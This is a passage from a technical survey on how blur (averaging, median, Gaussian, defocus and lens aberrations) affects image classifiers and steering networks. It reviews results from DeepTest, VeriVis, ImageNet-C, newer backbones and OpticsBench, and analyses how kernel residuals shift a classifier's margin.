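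DeepTest's three networks came from a contest run by the education company Udacity, in which programs predicted a human driver's steering from front-camera images. Rambo, which finished second, combines three convolutional networks and takes the differences between consecutive frames as input. Chauffeur, which finished third, feeds features from the last 100 frames into a network with a memory. Epoch, which finished sixth, is a single convolutional network.

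A steering angle is a continuous number, and a small change in it is safe, so DeepTest needs a tolerance. It accepts a result if

(h − t)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here h is the human driver's angle, t is the network's angle on the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. The tester chooses λ. Angles are expressed as fractions of the car's maximum steering angle, 25 degrees. The MSE was 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch. At λ = 5, their angles could differ from the human's by up to 12.5, 13.7 and 17.7 degrees, respectively, without DeepTest reporting a failure. The test therefore detects only large errors, and it allows larger errors from less accurate networks.

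The rule compares the network's output with the human driver's, rather than with the network's output on the original image. It therefore needs labels, and it can attribute to a filter an error that the network already made on the original. This probably did not happen often, since across all the transformations the images that failed had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals.

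A second condition drops any setting that shifts the network's mean squared error over all images by more than a limit, ε. Tian and colleagues added it because a large rotation, for example, can change the correct steering angle. But for blur, it would also exclude from the count any kernel that disrupted the network's predictions on most images.

The table gives the failures at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. The last row also covers contrast, rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting.

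| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, all four filters | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| All seven simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |

Blur caused fewer failures than brightness in every network, but the gap ranges from 3 against 97 in Chauffeur to 27 against 32 in Epoch. DeepTest did not match the strengths of the two changes, and its brightness settings went as high as 100 steps out of 255, so the totals do not show that blur is less harmful. The totals also depend heavily on the tolerance, λ. With ε still at 0.03, the seven simple changes together gave 23,391 failures at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. Tian and colleagues checked the 330 by hand and judged 27 to be false alarms.

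Converting the blur failure counts into rates takes some guesswork. In a related experiment, the team applied each change to 1,000 photographs at ten settings. If the counts come from the same photographs, each network was tested on 10,000 blurred versions, and Epoch's 27 failures are a rate of about 0.3%.

DeepTest also tracked how many neurons each altered image activated, on the theory that a test that exercises more of a network will expose more faults. In Epoch, blur raised the number of active neurons by 21%, the smallest rise of the seven changes, yet it caused more failures than contrast (12), rotation (13) or scaling (10).

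DeepTest's main weakness as a comparison of filters is that it reports only one count of blur failures per network. Seven of its ten blur settings are averaging or Gaussian filters, two are medians and one is bilateral, and any of them could have produced most of the failures. The networks also output an angle rather than a class, so there are no labels to flip. When Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on altered images, they used only images with added fog and rain.

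### VeriVis: why trying every size is a proof

VeriVis applies the strict rule to classifiers. The top label must stay the same after filtering, so its "violations" are flips.

Testing usually cannot prove that a program has no faults, because some inputs remain untried. But kernel sizes are whole numbers, so every size in a given range can be tested. Averaging with sizes from 2 to 10, for example, can turn a given photograph into only nine images. A trained network computes the same scores each time it runs on the same image, so if the label stays the same for all nine, no averaging filter in that range can change it for that photograph.

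Pei and colleagues extend the argument to changes with continuous settings. Pixel positions and values are whole numbers, so many slightly different rotation angles produce the same image, and the tester needs to try only one angle from each group. Testing rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction on a 224×224 image still takes up to 95,496 trials. Blur needs far fewer, and checking all nine averaging sizes on the network VGG-19 took 1.4 seconds per photograph on a laptop.

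Such a proof holds only for one photograph, one filter and one range of sizes. The Gaussian filter fits this scheme less easily because its sigma can take any value. Proofs over a continuous range of blur use other methods.

Enumeration does not require knowing the network's design or weights, so Pei and colleagues could test five commercial image-recognition services as well as six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

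### Averaging against median on the same classifiers

The table shows how many of the nine averaging sizes and four median sizes changed the top label, on average across ten photographs. Each percentage is that count divided by the number of sizes tried.

| System | Averaging, flips out of 9 | Rate | Median, flips out of 4 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.0 | 56% | 2.7 | 68% |
| VGG-19 | 2.5 | 28% | 2.0 | 50% |
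| MobileNet | 3.7 | 41% | 1.8 | 45% |
| Xception | 1.7 | 19% | 2.0 | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 4.0 | 44% | 1.5 | 38% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.0 | 67% | 2.1 | 53% |
| Google | 3.1 | 34% | 3.1 | 78% |
| Clarifai | 6.0 | 67% | 2.8 | 70% |
| IBM | 5.6 | 62% | 2.1 | 53% |
| Microsoft | 0.5 | 6% | 1.8 | 45% |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 39% | 1.6 | 40% |

Per kernel size tried, the median filter flipped more labels than averaging on eight of the eleven systems. Across the six ImageNet networks, the mean rate was 50% for the median and 42% for averaging. The raw counts are higher for averaging only because VeriVis tried more than twice as many averaging sizes. Both sets of sizes have a mean of 6 pixels, so neither filter had wider kernels overall, although filters of equal width are not necessarily equally strong.

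With only ten photographs, replacing one that never flips with one that flips at every size would move a rate by ten percentage points. That is more than the gap between the filters for MobileNet, Inception-v3, Clarifai, IBM or Amazon. The gap exceeds 20 points only for VGG-19, Xception, Google and Microsoft, and in all four the median filter caused more flips. This may be because the median deletes thin lines, which averaging only fades, but VeriVis did not test this.

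The networks' ranking also depends on the filter. Xception was the steadiest of the six under averaging, but its predictions flipped at half of the median filter sizes. Inception-v3 was the steadiest under the median filter but only fourth under averaging. Even allowing for the small sample, a network's good result with one of these filters is weak evidence that it will do well with the other.

The services' figures need to be interpreted with extra care because their labels overlap. After averaging, Clarifai's top label for one photograph changed from "scissors" to "business", which may be a loose description of the same scene. Other changes were plainly wrong. After median filtering, Microsoft's service labelled a picture "fungus", although its labels for the original had included "tree", "animal" and "ape". The figures also describe the services as they were in 2017.

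When a filter changed the predicted label, the new label was often the classifier's second guess for the original image. Pei and colleagues tried a looser rule that accepts the new label if it was among the classifier's top k guesses for the original. Raising k from 1 to 2 cut the violations sharply, and raising it further made less difference.

VeriVis also reported results for averaging and median filters separately on steering networks, counting a violation when the output moved by more than 0.1 from its original value. Rambo, one of DeepTest's three networks, had violations at 40% of averaging filter sizes and 43% of median filter sizes. Another network, Dave-dropout, had violations at 12% and 63%. In one Dave-dropout failure, a median filter changed an almost straight course into a 38-degree right turn.

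### One hundred thousand photographs, thresholds and retraining

One VeriVis result is based on a much larger sample. Pei and colleagues ran MobileNet on all 100,000 test images of the ImageNet contest. For 28,509 of them, or 28.5%, the predicted label stayed the same at every median filter size tested. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%.

If 70.7% of the labels were right and only 28.5% of all labels were stable, then at least 42.2% of the images had a correct label that some median filter changed. The share is higher if any stable labels were wrong. An image counts as unstable if its label changes at any of the four filter sizes, so these figures are little guide to the effect of the mildest filter, the 3×3 median. The network was only slightly more stable under mirroring, with 32.8% of labels unchanged across all three mirrored versions of the image (left to right, top to bottom,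 and both at once).

Averaging failures tended to persist as the kernel widened. For one photograph, MobileNet's label tended to stay changed once the kernel was wider than about 6 pixels. Brightness failures were scattered across the brightness range. Testing only the widest averaging kernel could still miss failures, because which stripes averaging reverses depends on the kernel size, so a wider kernel could in principle restore a label that a narrower one had changed.

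When Pei and colleagues combined averaging with brightness changes and small shifts, MobileNet had more violations than the separate results suggested. The number exceeded the product of the counts for the individual changes.

They also retrained VGG-16 on violation-causing images altered by averaging, brightness changes or shifting, but did not do this for the median filter. On ten test photographs, the average number of violations fell by up to 60.2%. Violations also fell by as much as about 60% when the training images came from photographs other than the ten in the test, so the improvement was not just memorisation.

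### Are the blurred images fair tests?

Zhang and colleagues objected in 2018 that DeepTest's blur, fog and rain look unrealistic. They argued that when a network fails on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault. Their printed examples show fog and rain, which DeepTest made by laying a smoky layer or streaks over the photograph. Their own tool used a generative network to produce snowy and rainy scenes and did not attempt blur. *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria* (Gao and Han, 2019) used a 3×3 Gaussian blur among other changes and likewise found that transformed images often looked unrealistic.

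The objection applies more to median and bilateral filters than to mild Gaussian or averaging filters, which resemble a slightly unfocused lens. No lens produces the effect of a median or bilateral filter, although software that removes noise may. A metamorphic test also doesn't require realistic images. A camera may never produce a median-filtered picture of a dog, but if the dog is still clearly a dog, a changed label exposes a real inconsistency in the classifier. However, failures on such images can't be used to estimate how often the classifier will fail in use.

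De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) state in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* that a change to a test image should preserve its meaning. If the change destroys the image's category, testers can't attribute a failure to the model, and if the change is too weak, the test is trivial. Their 50 techniques for testing image search include a Gaussian blur with a 5-pixel kernel.

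Human judges can help set the limit on blur strength. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a tool that tests driver-assistance systems with blurs including Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom. Three assessors independently increased each effect until they could no longer tell from the picture how to drive. The tool's maximum strength is just below that point, and the tool reaches it in five equal steps.

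PerturbationDrive can also blur the camera feed while a simulated car is driving, which shows whether a wrong steering angle leads to a failed drive. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a car completed every drive on unaltered images in two simulators. Under Gaussian blur, it completed 94% in both. Motion blur lowered the rate to 84% in one simulator and 94% in the other. In the first simulator, Gaussian blur also raised the measure of jitter in successful drives from 2.8% to 11.8%.

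The median and bilateral filters are now largely absent from this kind of testing. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) takes its 41 camera effects from PerturbationDrive. Its blur effects are defocus, glass, motion, zoom, Gaussian, low-pass and high-pass filtering. Current driving tests of this kind therefore add evidence about Gaussian blur, but not about how it compares with median or bilateral filtering.

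*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tests classifiers on combined changes. On German traffic signs, it combines Gaussian blur with darkening and video-transmission errors, each at six levels including zero, which makes 216 combinations. The tool runs only the tests with at most two changes applied and trains a second model to predict the network's accuracy on the rest. Across five tasks, the predicted accuracy for whole groups of combinations was off by less than seven percentage points on average.

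Arif and colleagues also looked for an automatic way to exclude images that had become unrecognisable. They used a standard score that measures how far a set of altered images departs from the originals. It helped somewhat, but recognisable and unrecognisable images could have the same score, so they leave the choice of cut-off to someone who knows the application.

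## ImageNet classifiers under increasing blur

Researchers can measure how blur affects a classifier's accuracy by blurring labelled test photographs in increasing amounts and counting the correct answers at each level. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) published what they describe as the first large-scale measurements of this kind on natural photographs.

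### The 2016 curves

Dodge and Karam tested four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The Caffe Reference Model, a version of the 2012 network AlexNet, and VGG-CNN-S each have five convolutional layers. VGG-16 has 13 and GoogLeNet has 21. The test set was 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each class.

The blur was Gaussian, with a standard deviation (sigma) of 1 to 9 pixels in steps of 1. The kernel was four sigmas wide, so it extended two sigmas from the centre. This truncation lowers the effective sigma by about 12%, so a nominal sigma of 9 acts like one of about 8.

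Accuracy fell considerably in all four networks, even at moderate blur. VGG-16, for example, correctly labelled one photograph "Persian cat" but switched to "toy poodle" at a sigma of 2. Noise had a similar effect, although accuracy fell more slowly in the two deeper networks than in the other two. At a noise standard deviation of 90, average accuracy was below 20%, while people could still recognise the images easily.

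JPEG compression did much less harm than blur. Accuracy began to fall only when the quality setting, which runs up to 100, dropped below 10. Reduced contrast also had little effect on accuracy. This ranking depends on the strengths chosen, because JPEG quality and blur sigma have no common scale. Blur is still the larger practical concern, because ordinary compression is far milder than a quality of 10, while a lens slightly out of focus can easily produce moderate blur.

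Dodge and Karam suggest that the networks rely on textures, which blur removes. They did not test this, but they compared VGG-16's internal responses to the cat photograph with and without blur. The difference was slight at the first convolutional layer but had grown large by the last.

### Four blurs and a spare: ImageNet-C

The 2016 curves were hard to compare with other people's results, because each team chose its own blur and its own strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed both in 2019. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. Four of the 15 are blurs:

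- Defocus blur averages over a disc, so it is a close relative of the averaging filter, with a round window instead of a square one.
- Glass blur imitates frosted glass. It shuffles nearby pixels between two light Gaussian blurs.
- Motion blur averages along a line.
- Zoom blur averages the image with enlarged copies of itself.

Gaussian blur is one of four extra corruptions, separate from the 15 in the main ImageNet-C suite, that researchers can use while developing a method so that they don't tune it to the test. Neither set includes a median or bilateral filter, so ImageNet-C scores don't directly measure the effect of those two filters. For the median filter, the VeriVis flip counts remain the better evidence.

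Hendrycks and Dietterich also ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, partly because Vasiljevic and colleagues found in 2016 that training on one type of blur did not carry over to others.

A severity of 3 means something different for each corruption. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassified 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. The benchmark therefore divides a network's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption:

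CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The result is the corruption error, usually written as a percentage. A score of 100 means the network does as badly as AlexNet on that corruption. The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE).

Defocus blur raises the error of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, from 23.9% to an average of 61.5%, or about three in five images. Its corruption error of 75 looks more moderate because that score is a percentage of AlexNet's average error, which is 82.0% under the same blur (0.75 × 82.0 = 61.5).

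A second score, the relative corruption error, measures only the error that corruption adds, by first subtracting each network's error on clean images. For defocus blur, that gives (61.5 − 23.9) / (82.0 − 43.5), or about 98%, where 43.5% is AlexNet's clean error. The published figure is 97 because of rounding.

| Blur | AlexNet's mean error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's mean error | ResNet-50's relative corruption error |
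|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 82.0% | 75 | 61.5% | 97 |
| Glass | 82.6% | 89 | 73.5% | 126 |
| Motion | 78.6% | 78 | 61.3% | 107 |
| Zoom | 79.8% | 80 | 63.8% | 110 |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet under all four blurs, but its accuracy fell by more percentage points under three of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that most of the improvement on corrupted images came from higher accuracy in general.

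That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points, which puts a more accurate network at a disadvantage because it has more accuracy to lose. ResNet-50 kept 51% of its clean accuracy under defocus blur, and AlexNet kept 32%. Under glass blur, they kept 35% and 31%. By this relative measure, ResNet-50 was more robust, though only slightly under glass blur.

Some networks of the same period did better on both measures. ResNeXt-50 had a clean error of 22.9%, one point below ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 68.2 against 76.7, and its mean relative score was 88.6 against 105.0. These scores are averages over all the corruptions, not just blur, but they show that two networks with nearly the same clean accuracy could differ substantially on damaged images.

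### Flickering labels: ImageNet-P

The companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of slightly altered frames to measure stability. Its score for motion and zoom blur is the flip probability:

FP = (pairs of neighbouring frames with different labels) / (all pairs of neighbouring frames)

AlexNet's flip probability was 9.3% for motion blur and 5.9% for zoom blur. ResNet-50's was 64% and 72% of AlexNet's, or about 6.0% and 4.3%. ResNet-50's label therefore changed 1.8 times on average over 30 steps of motion blur. Gaussian blur is again an extra here, and AlexNet's flip probability for it was 2.8%.

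ImageNet-P's flip rate for blur counts label changes between consecutive steps, so it differs from the flip rate between an original and its blurred version. A label that changes once in 30 steps and stays changed gives a rate of 3.3%, while one that alternates between "cat" and "dog" at every step gives 100%, even if it ends where it began. This makes ImageNet-P better suited to video, where flickering labels are themselves a problem.

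### Newer networks on the same kinds of blur

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison with ResNet-50. It tested ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-V2 (a convolutional network with a modernised design) and ViT-B/16 (a mid-sized vision transformer) on the same defocus blur. The accuracies in the table assume 50 images per class, as in ImageNet's validation set.

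| Network | Errors per class, severity 3 | Accuracy | Errors per class, severity 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.2 | 34% | 43.8 | 12% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 23.3 | 53% | 36.1 | 28% |
| ViT-B/16 | – | – | 30.4 | 39% |

At blur severity 5, the transformer made 31% fewer errors than ResNet-50 but still misclassified three in five images. Gains over ResNet-50 were larger under Gaussian noise of the same severity, where the transformer made 43% fewer errors. ConvNeXt-V2 made 36% fewer errors than ResNet-50 under noise, compared with 18% fewer under defocus blur.

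Larger transformers do better on blurred images. In *NEO* (2025), a study of ways to adapt a network to damaged images, the unadapted ViT-Small correctly classified 22.9% of ImageNet-C images with glass blur and 32.5% of those with zoom blur. ViT-Large correctly classified 44.8% and 55.0%. The samples had only 512 images, but the gaps of more than 20 points far exceed the reported uncertainty of less than one point.

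A uniform blur is also a simplification, because a real lens blurs near and far objects differently. The ImageNet-3DCC benchmark accounts for distance. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) reports that an unadapted ViT-Base had an accuracy of 71.1% at severity 5 when the focus was near and 62.6% when it was far. Accuracy was 45.6% with camera movement across the scene and 49.3% with movement towards it. Smaller transformers scored 28% to 37% on the two movement blurs in *Later Is Better* (2026), but that study also discarded or merged some image patches to save computing time, so size is not the only difference.

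The most capable current models for this purpose are backbones, large networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two backbones on ImageNet under nine kinds of alteration. The first was the largest version of Meta's DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabeled images and to which they added a linear classifier. The second was OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images and can classify a photograph by finding the class name whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's.

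| Backbone | Clean | Defocus blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 86.6% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 59.0% |

These small losses are averages over a range of strengths that Liu and colleagues chose, so they cannot be compared with ResNet-50's large losses on ImageNet-C. Within the study, defocus and glass blur reduced both backbones' accuracy more than any of the other seven alterations, which included noise, compression and fog. On Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, frost reduced accuracy the most, followed by defocus blur.

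Liu and colleagues also measured how far the embeddings moved, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of an image. Transformer embeddings moved less than those of convolutional networks of similar size with the same CLIP training. Defocus blur moved the embeddings of the second-largest DINOv2 further than CLIP's, with mean radii of 0.146 and 0.108, yet CLIP's classifier lost more accuracy than the one on the largest DINOv2. Larger margins in the DINOv2 classifier could explain this, although the comparison is not strict because the DINOv2 sizes differ.

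*Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) tested a small version of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, and two other networks on blurred versions of CIFAR-10's tiny images.

| Network | Defocus, severity 2 | Defocus, severity 3 | Motion, severity 2 | Motion, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.8% | 61.1% | 57.8% | 46.5% |
| DINOv3 ViT-S/16 | 76.9% | 71.4% | 68.0% | 63.0% |
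| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86.3% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 71.3% |

With each one-step increase in defocus blur severity, ResNet-50 lost about ten points, DINOv3 five or six, and CLIP three. Under motion blur, DINOv3 lost less than CLIP. The older CLIP model scored higher than DINOv3 throughout, but it is a larger network than the small DINOv3 tested. The small model's performance is weak evidence of how the full DINOv3, which has 7 billion weights, would perform.

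### More than higher clean accuracy?

Backbones with the same clean accuracy can differ noticeably in how many errors they make on corrupted images, so robustness is not only a by-product of clean accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) compares many backbones by training a linear classifier on each and leaving the backbone unchanged. The last column of the table is an error score for the whole of ImageNet-C, so lower is better.

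| Backbone | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

SigLIP 2, Google's backbone trained on images with text, slightly beats DINOv3 on clean photographs, but its error score on corrupted ones is about 1.5 times DINOv3's. Size does not explain the ranking, since EVA-CLIP is the largest of the five models at 18 billion weights. The kind of training does not explain it either, since PEcore also learned from images with text and comes second. Franca learned without text, as DINOv3 did, and has an error score of 40.0.

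All five scores are far below those of 2019, when ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and an average plain error rate of about 61%. The improvement is therefore large whether the column reports mCE or plain error rate. Larger inputs may explain part of it, because the backbones received images of 448 or 512 pixels instead of the usual 224.

Something other than clean accuracy has therefore improved, at least for corruptions in general. The evidence is weaker for blur alone, since only four of the 15 corruptions are blurs and a backbone's score could come from the other 11. But the results of Liu and colleagues suggest the same improvement for blur. DINOv2's clean accuracy was 18 points higher than CLIP's, yet it lost about half as many points under defocus blur (4.4 against 8.3), whereas in 2019 the more accurate network usually lost more. However, the DINOv2 classifier had trained on ImageNet's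 labels and the CLIP one had not, which may have given DINOv2 larger margins.

Strong blur still greatly reduces accuracy. In 2019, defocus blur lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 38 points on average, and the mid-sized transformer in the 2026 comparison still misclassifies most images at severity 5.

### Cell images and the search for a threshold

In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) report something close to a safe amount of blur, below which accuracy hardly changes. Such a threshold would help people set limits for image quality. They classified single cells in stained tissue from 303 patients with colorectal cancer. Each image was 40×40 pixels, and the networks had up to 4,096 examples of each cell type.

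The table covers three of their networks. ResNet is a small convolutional network with 2.3 million weights, and CustomViT is a transformer of similar size that cuts each image into 25 patches. Both were trained from scratch on the cells. UNI is a transformer with 303 million weights that was trained beforehand on other images, including tissue, and it needs the cells enlarged to 224 pixels. The scores are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. This measure combines the share of the network's labels that are right for each cell type with the share of that type's cells it finds, then averages over the types. Where a table entry has two numbers, the first is for blur applied after resizing to 40 pixels and the second is for blur applied before.

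| Sigma | ResNet | CustomViT | UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| no blur | 0.554 | 0.917 | 0.780 |
| 0.4 | 0.552 / 0.548 | 0.913 / 0.906 | 0.779 / 0.766 |
| 0.8 | 0.528 / 0.527 | 0.843 / 0.839 | 0.673 / 0.676 |
| 1.6 | 0.445 / 0.435 | 0.598 / 0.580 | 0.465 / 0.469 |

All three networks were nearly stable up to a sigma of 0.4 and lost accuracy quickly from 0.8. Blurring before or after resizing made little difference, and every gap was below 0.02. When blurring came first, Kagiyama and colleagues scaled the blur to the size of the original image so that it covered the same share of the cell. The similar results suggest that this correction works.

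CustomViT had the highest score at every blur strength, but the two transformers, CustomViT and UNI, declined most steeply. At a sigma of 1.6, with blur applied after resizing, CustomViT lost 35% of its clean score, UNI 40% and ResNet 20%. On ImageNet, transformers usually withstand blur better than convolutional networks. A likely reason for the difference is that ResNet never learned to use the finest details of these cells, which blur removes. Its clean score of 0.554 may depend mostly on colour and overall shape, which survive blur, while CustomViT's extra accuracy comes from the fine detail.

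Each sigma tested was twice the last, so the word "threshold" should be read with some caution. A sampled Gaussian gives the centre pixel 84% of the weight at a sigma of 0.4, 25% at 0.8 and 6% at 1.6. Kagiyama and colleagues used software that approximates the Gaussian by repeated averaging, so their weights differ somewhat. Up to a sigma of 0.4, the filter changes the image very little, and any working classifier's predictions should be nearly stable.

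When sigma doubles at each step, a smooth curve can look like a threshold. If the loss grew in proportion to sigma squared, each doubling would multiply it by four. With blur before resizing, ResNet's loss was 0.005, 0.027 and 0.118 at the last three settings, so it grew about fivefold and then about fourfold, which is close to a smooth acceleration with no threshold. UNI's loss fits a threshold better. With blur after resizing, it rose from less than 0.001 at sigma 0.4 to 0.107 at 0.8, and locating the threshold would require testing settings between those two.

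These sigma values do not carry over to other images in any simple way. Scaling sigma with image width would turn 0.8 on a 40-pixel cell into about 4.5 on a 224-pixel photograph, but Dodge and Karam's cat was already classified as a poodle at 2. Keeping the same sigma in pixels works no better. At a sigma of 0.5, Kalita and Singh's Gaussian blur changed labels far more often on tiny images than on larger photographs.

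The effect of blur also depends on the classes a model has to tell apart. Blur may remove the markings that identify a bird's species while leaving it plainly recognisable as a bird. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tested a transformer-based classifier that identifies bird species from attributes such as wing colour. Its accuracy fell from 77.7% on clean photographs to 69% at the mildest of five levels of motion blur.

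## Kernels of equal strength but different shape

Two blurs can remove the same amount of sharpness from an image and still lead a classifier to different labels because their *residuals* differ. The residual is the filtered image minus the original. If blur darkens a pixel from 190 to 110, the residual there is −80.

### How the residual moves the margin

The filtered image is the original plus the residual. For a small residual, the classifier's margin changes by about

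change in margin ≈ Σ s(p) × r(p)

Here r(p) is the residual at pixel p, and s(p) is how much the margin rises when that pixel becomes one unit brighter. The values of s(p) across all pixels form the margin's gradient, so the sum is the dot product of the gradient and the residual. The label flips if the change takes the margin below zero.

A small residual can flip the label if it lines up with the slopes, while a larger one leaves the label unchanged if it falls where the slopes are zero or if its effects cancel. Pixel distance therefore predicted label flips poorly in Kalita and Singh's experiments.

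The table shows an invented four-pixel image that darkens equally from left to right and from top to bottom. One blur averages each row and the other averages each column. The linear classifier's margin is 0.5 × (left column − right column) − 30.

| Image | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Length of residual | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 100 | 100 | 20 | – | 50 |
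| Rows averaged | 140 | 140 | 60 | 60 | 80 | −30 |
| Columns averaged | 140 | 60 | 140 | 60 | 80 | 50 |

Both blurs move the image by the same distance and remove the same amount of contrast. Averaging the rows gives a residual of −40, +40, −40, +40. With slopes of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, this residual lowers the margin by 80, from 50 to −30, which flips the label. No residual of the same length could lower it more. Averaging the columns removes only the contrast between top and bottom, which this classifier does not use, so the margin stays at 50.

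For a convolution, the frequency response determines the residual:

residual at each frequency = image content × (response − 1)

A response of 1 leaves no residual, and a response of 0 removes the wave. The 3×3 average has a response of −1/3 to one-pixel stripes, so its residual is 4/3 as large as the stripes. A frequency contributes to a flip only if the image contains it, the kernel alters it and the margin depends on it. Two kernels with the same response at most frequencies can still lead to different labels if they differ at one that affects the margin. Median and bilateral filters also leave a residual, but they have no frequency response to predict it from.

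The dot product estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but in a neural network the slopes change with the image, so the estimate can fail under strong blur. Suppose the margin in the example were 50 − max(0, 100 − D), where D is the left column minus the right. D is 160 in the original, so small changes to the image don't affect the margin and every slope is zero. The estimated change is therefore zero for any blur, but averaging the rows reduces D to 0 and the margin to −50. The estimate can also miss a flip to a third class, because it uses only the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival.

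### Measuring sensitivity to each frequency

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how sensitive classifiers are to each frequency. They added a single wave of fixed strength to test images, recorded the error rate and repeated this for every frequency and direction. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

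Adding random noise to the training images changed this map, as did adversarial training, which uses images with adversarial perturbations. Both methods made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest.

Many blurs mainly change high frequencies, so one might expect both methods to help against them. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for each corruption, averaged over five severities.

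| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise added | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 24 points under glass blur but lowered it by almost four under motion blur. Fog mostly changes low frequencies, and both methods made it much more harmful, as the map predicts. Dividing high from low frequencies therefore separates blur from fog fairly well but does not explain the differences between blurs.

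Yin and colleagues also found a case that contradicts the frequency account. They trained a network on random noise whose average strength matched that of fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the content in natural images is at low frequencies.

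Maps of average sensitivity also leave out where a wave's bright and dark stripes fall. This position matters because shifting a wave by half its length swaps the stripes and reverses the wave's first-order effect on the margin. In addition, the mapping experiment adds new waves, whereas blur changes those already in the image.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, split a network's gradient into frequencies to measure its sensitivity to each one. They found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. A kernel that is mild for one classifier may therefore harm another.

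### Lens blurs matched to a disc

In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) tried to hold the strength of a blur constant while changing its shape. They used ImageNet-C's disc-shaped defocus kernel as the reference. Real lenses rarely spread a point of light into an even disc. Coma gives the point a tail like a comet's, trefoil gives it three arms, and astigmatism spreads it more in some directions than in others. A fourth type combines defocus with spherical aberration, in which light passing through the edge of the lens focuses at a different distance than light passing through the middle.

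For each of the disc's five severities, Müller and colleagues began with an informed guess at the size of the lens error. They adjusted it in steps of a tenth of a wavelength of light and kept the best overall fit on three sets of measures:

- The contrast that the kernel preserves at each frequency, in four directions. They compared the frequency at which contrast falls to half and the area under the contrast curve.
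- The similarity of the two kernels, on two standard image-similarity scores.
- The similarity and sharpness of two blurred test charts, one with a slanted edge and one with scattered discs of many sizes.

The match is only approximate, since a best overall fit can leave differences on each measure. The contrast curve also does not show whether a kernel reverses or shifts a wave. Responses of 0.5 and −0.5 both preserve half the contrast, but the residual is half as large as the wave in the first case and one and a half times as large in the second. The lens kernels also blur red, green and blue differently, which produces coloured fringes, while the disc blurs all three equally. Some of the measured differences may therefore come from colour.

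The resulting benchmark, OpticsBench, applies the four lens blurs at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing a million blurred images. Müller and colleagues tested 70 networks on it and ran a more detailed comparison on 100 of the ImageNet classes. The table shows average results from that comparison for five conventionally trained networks, whose mean accuracy on sharp images was 78.7%.

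| Kernel | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 54.4% | 31.1% | 14.9% |
| Astigmatism | 49.3% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| Defocus and spherical | 49.8% | 28.1% | 13.9% |
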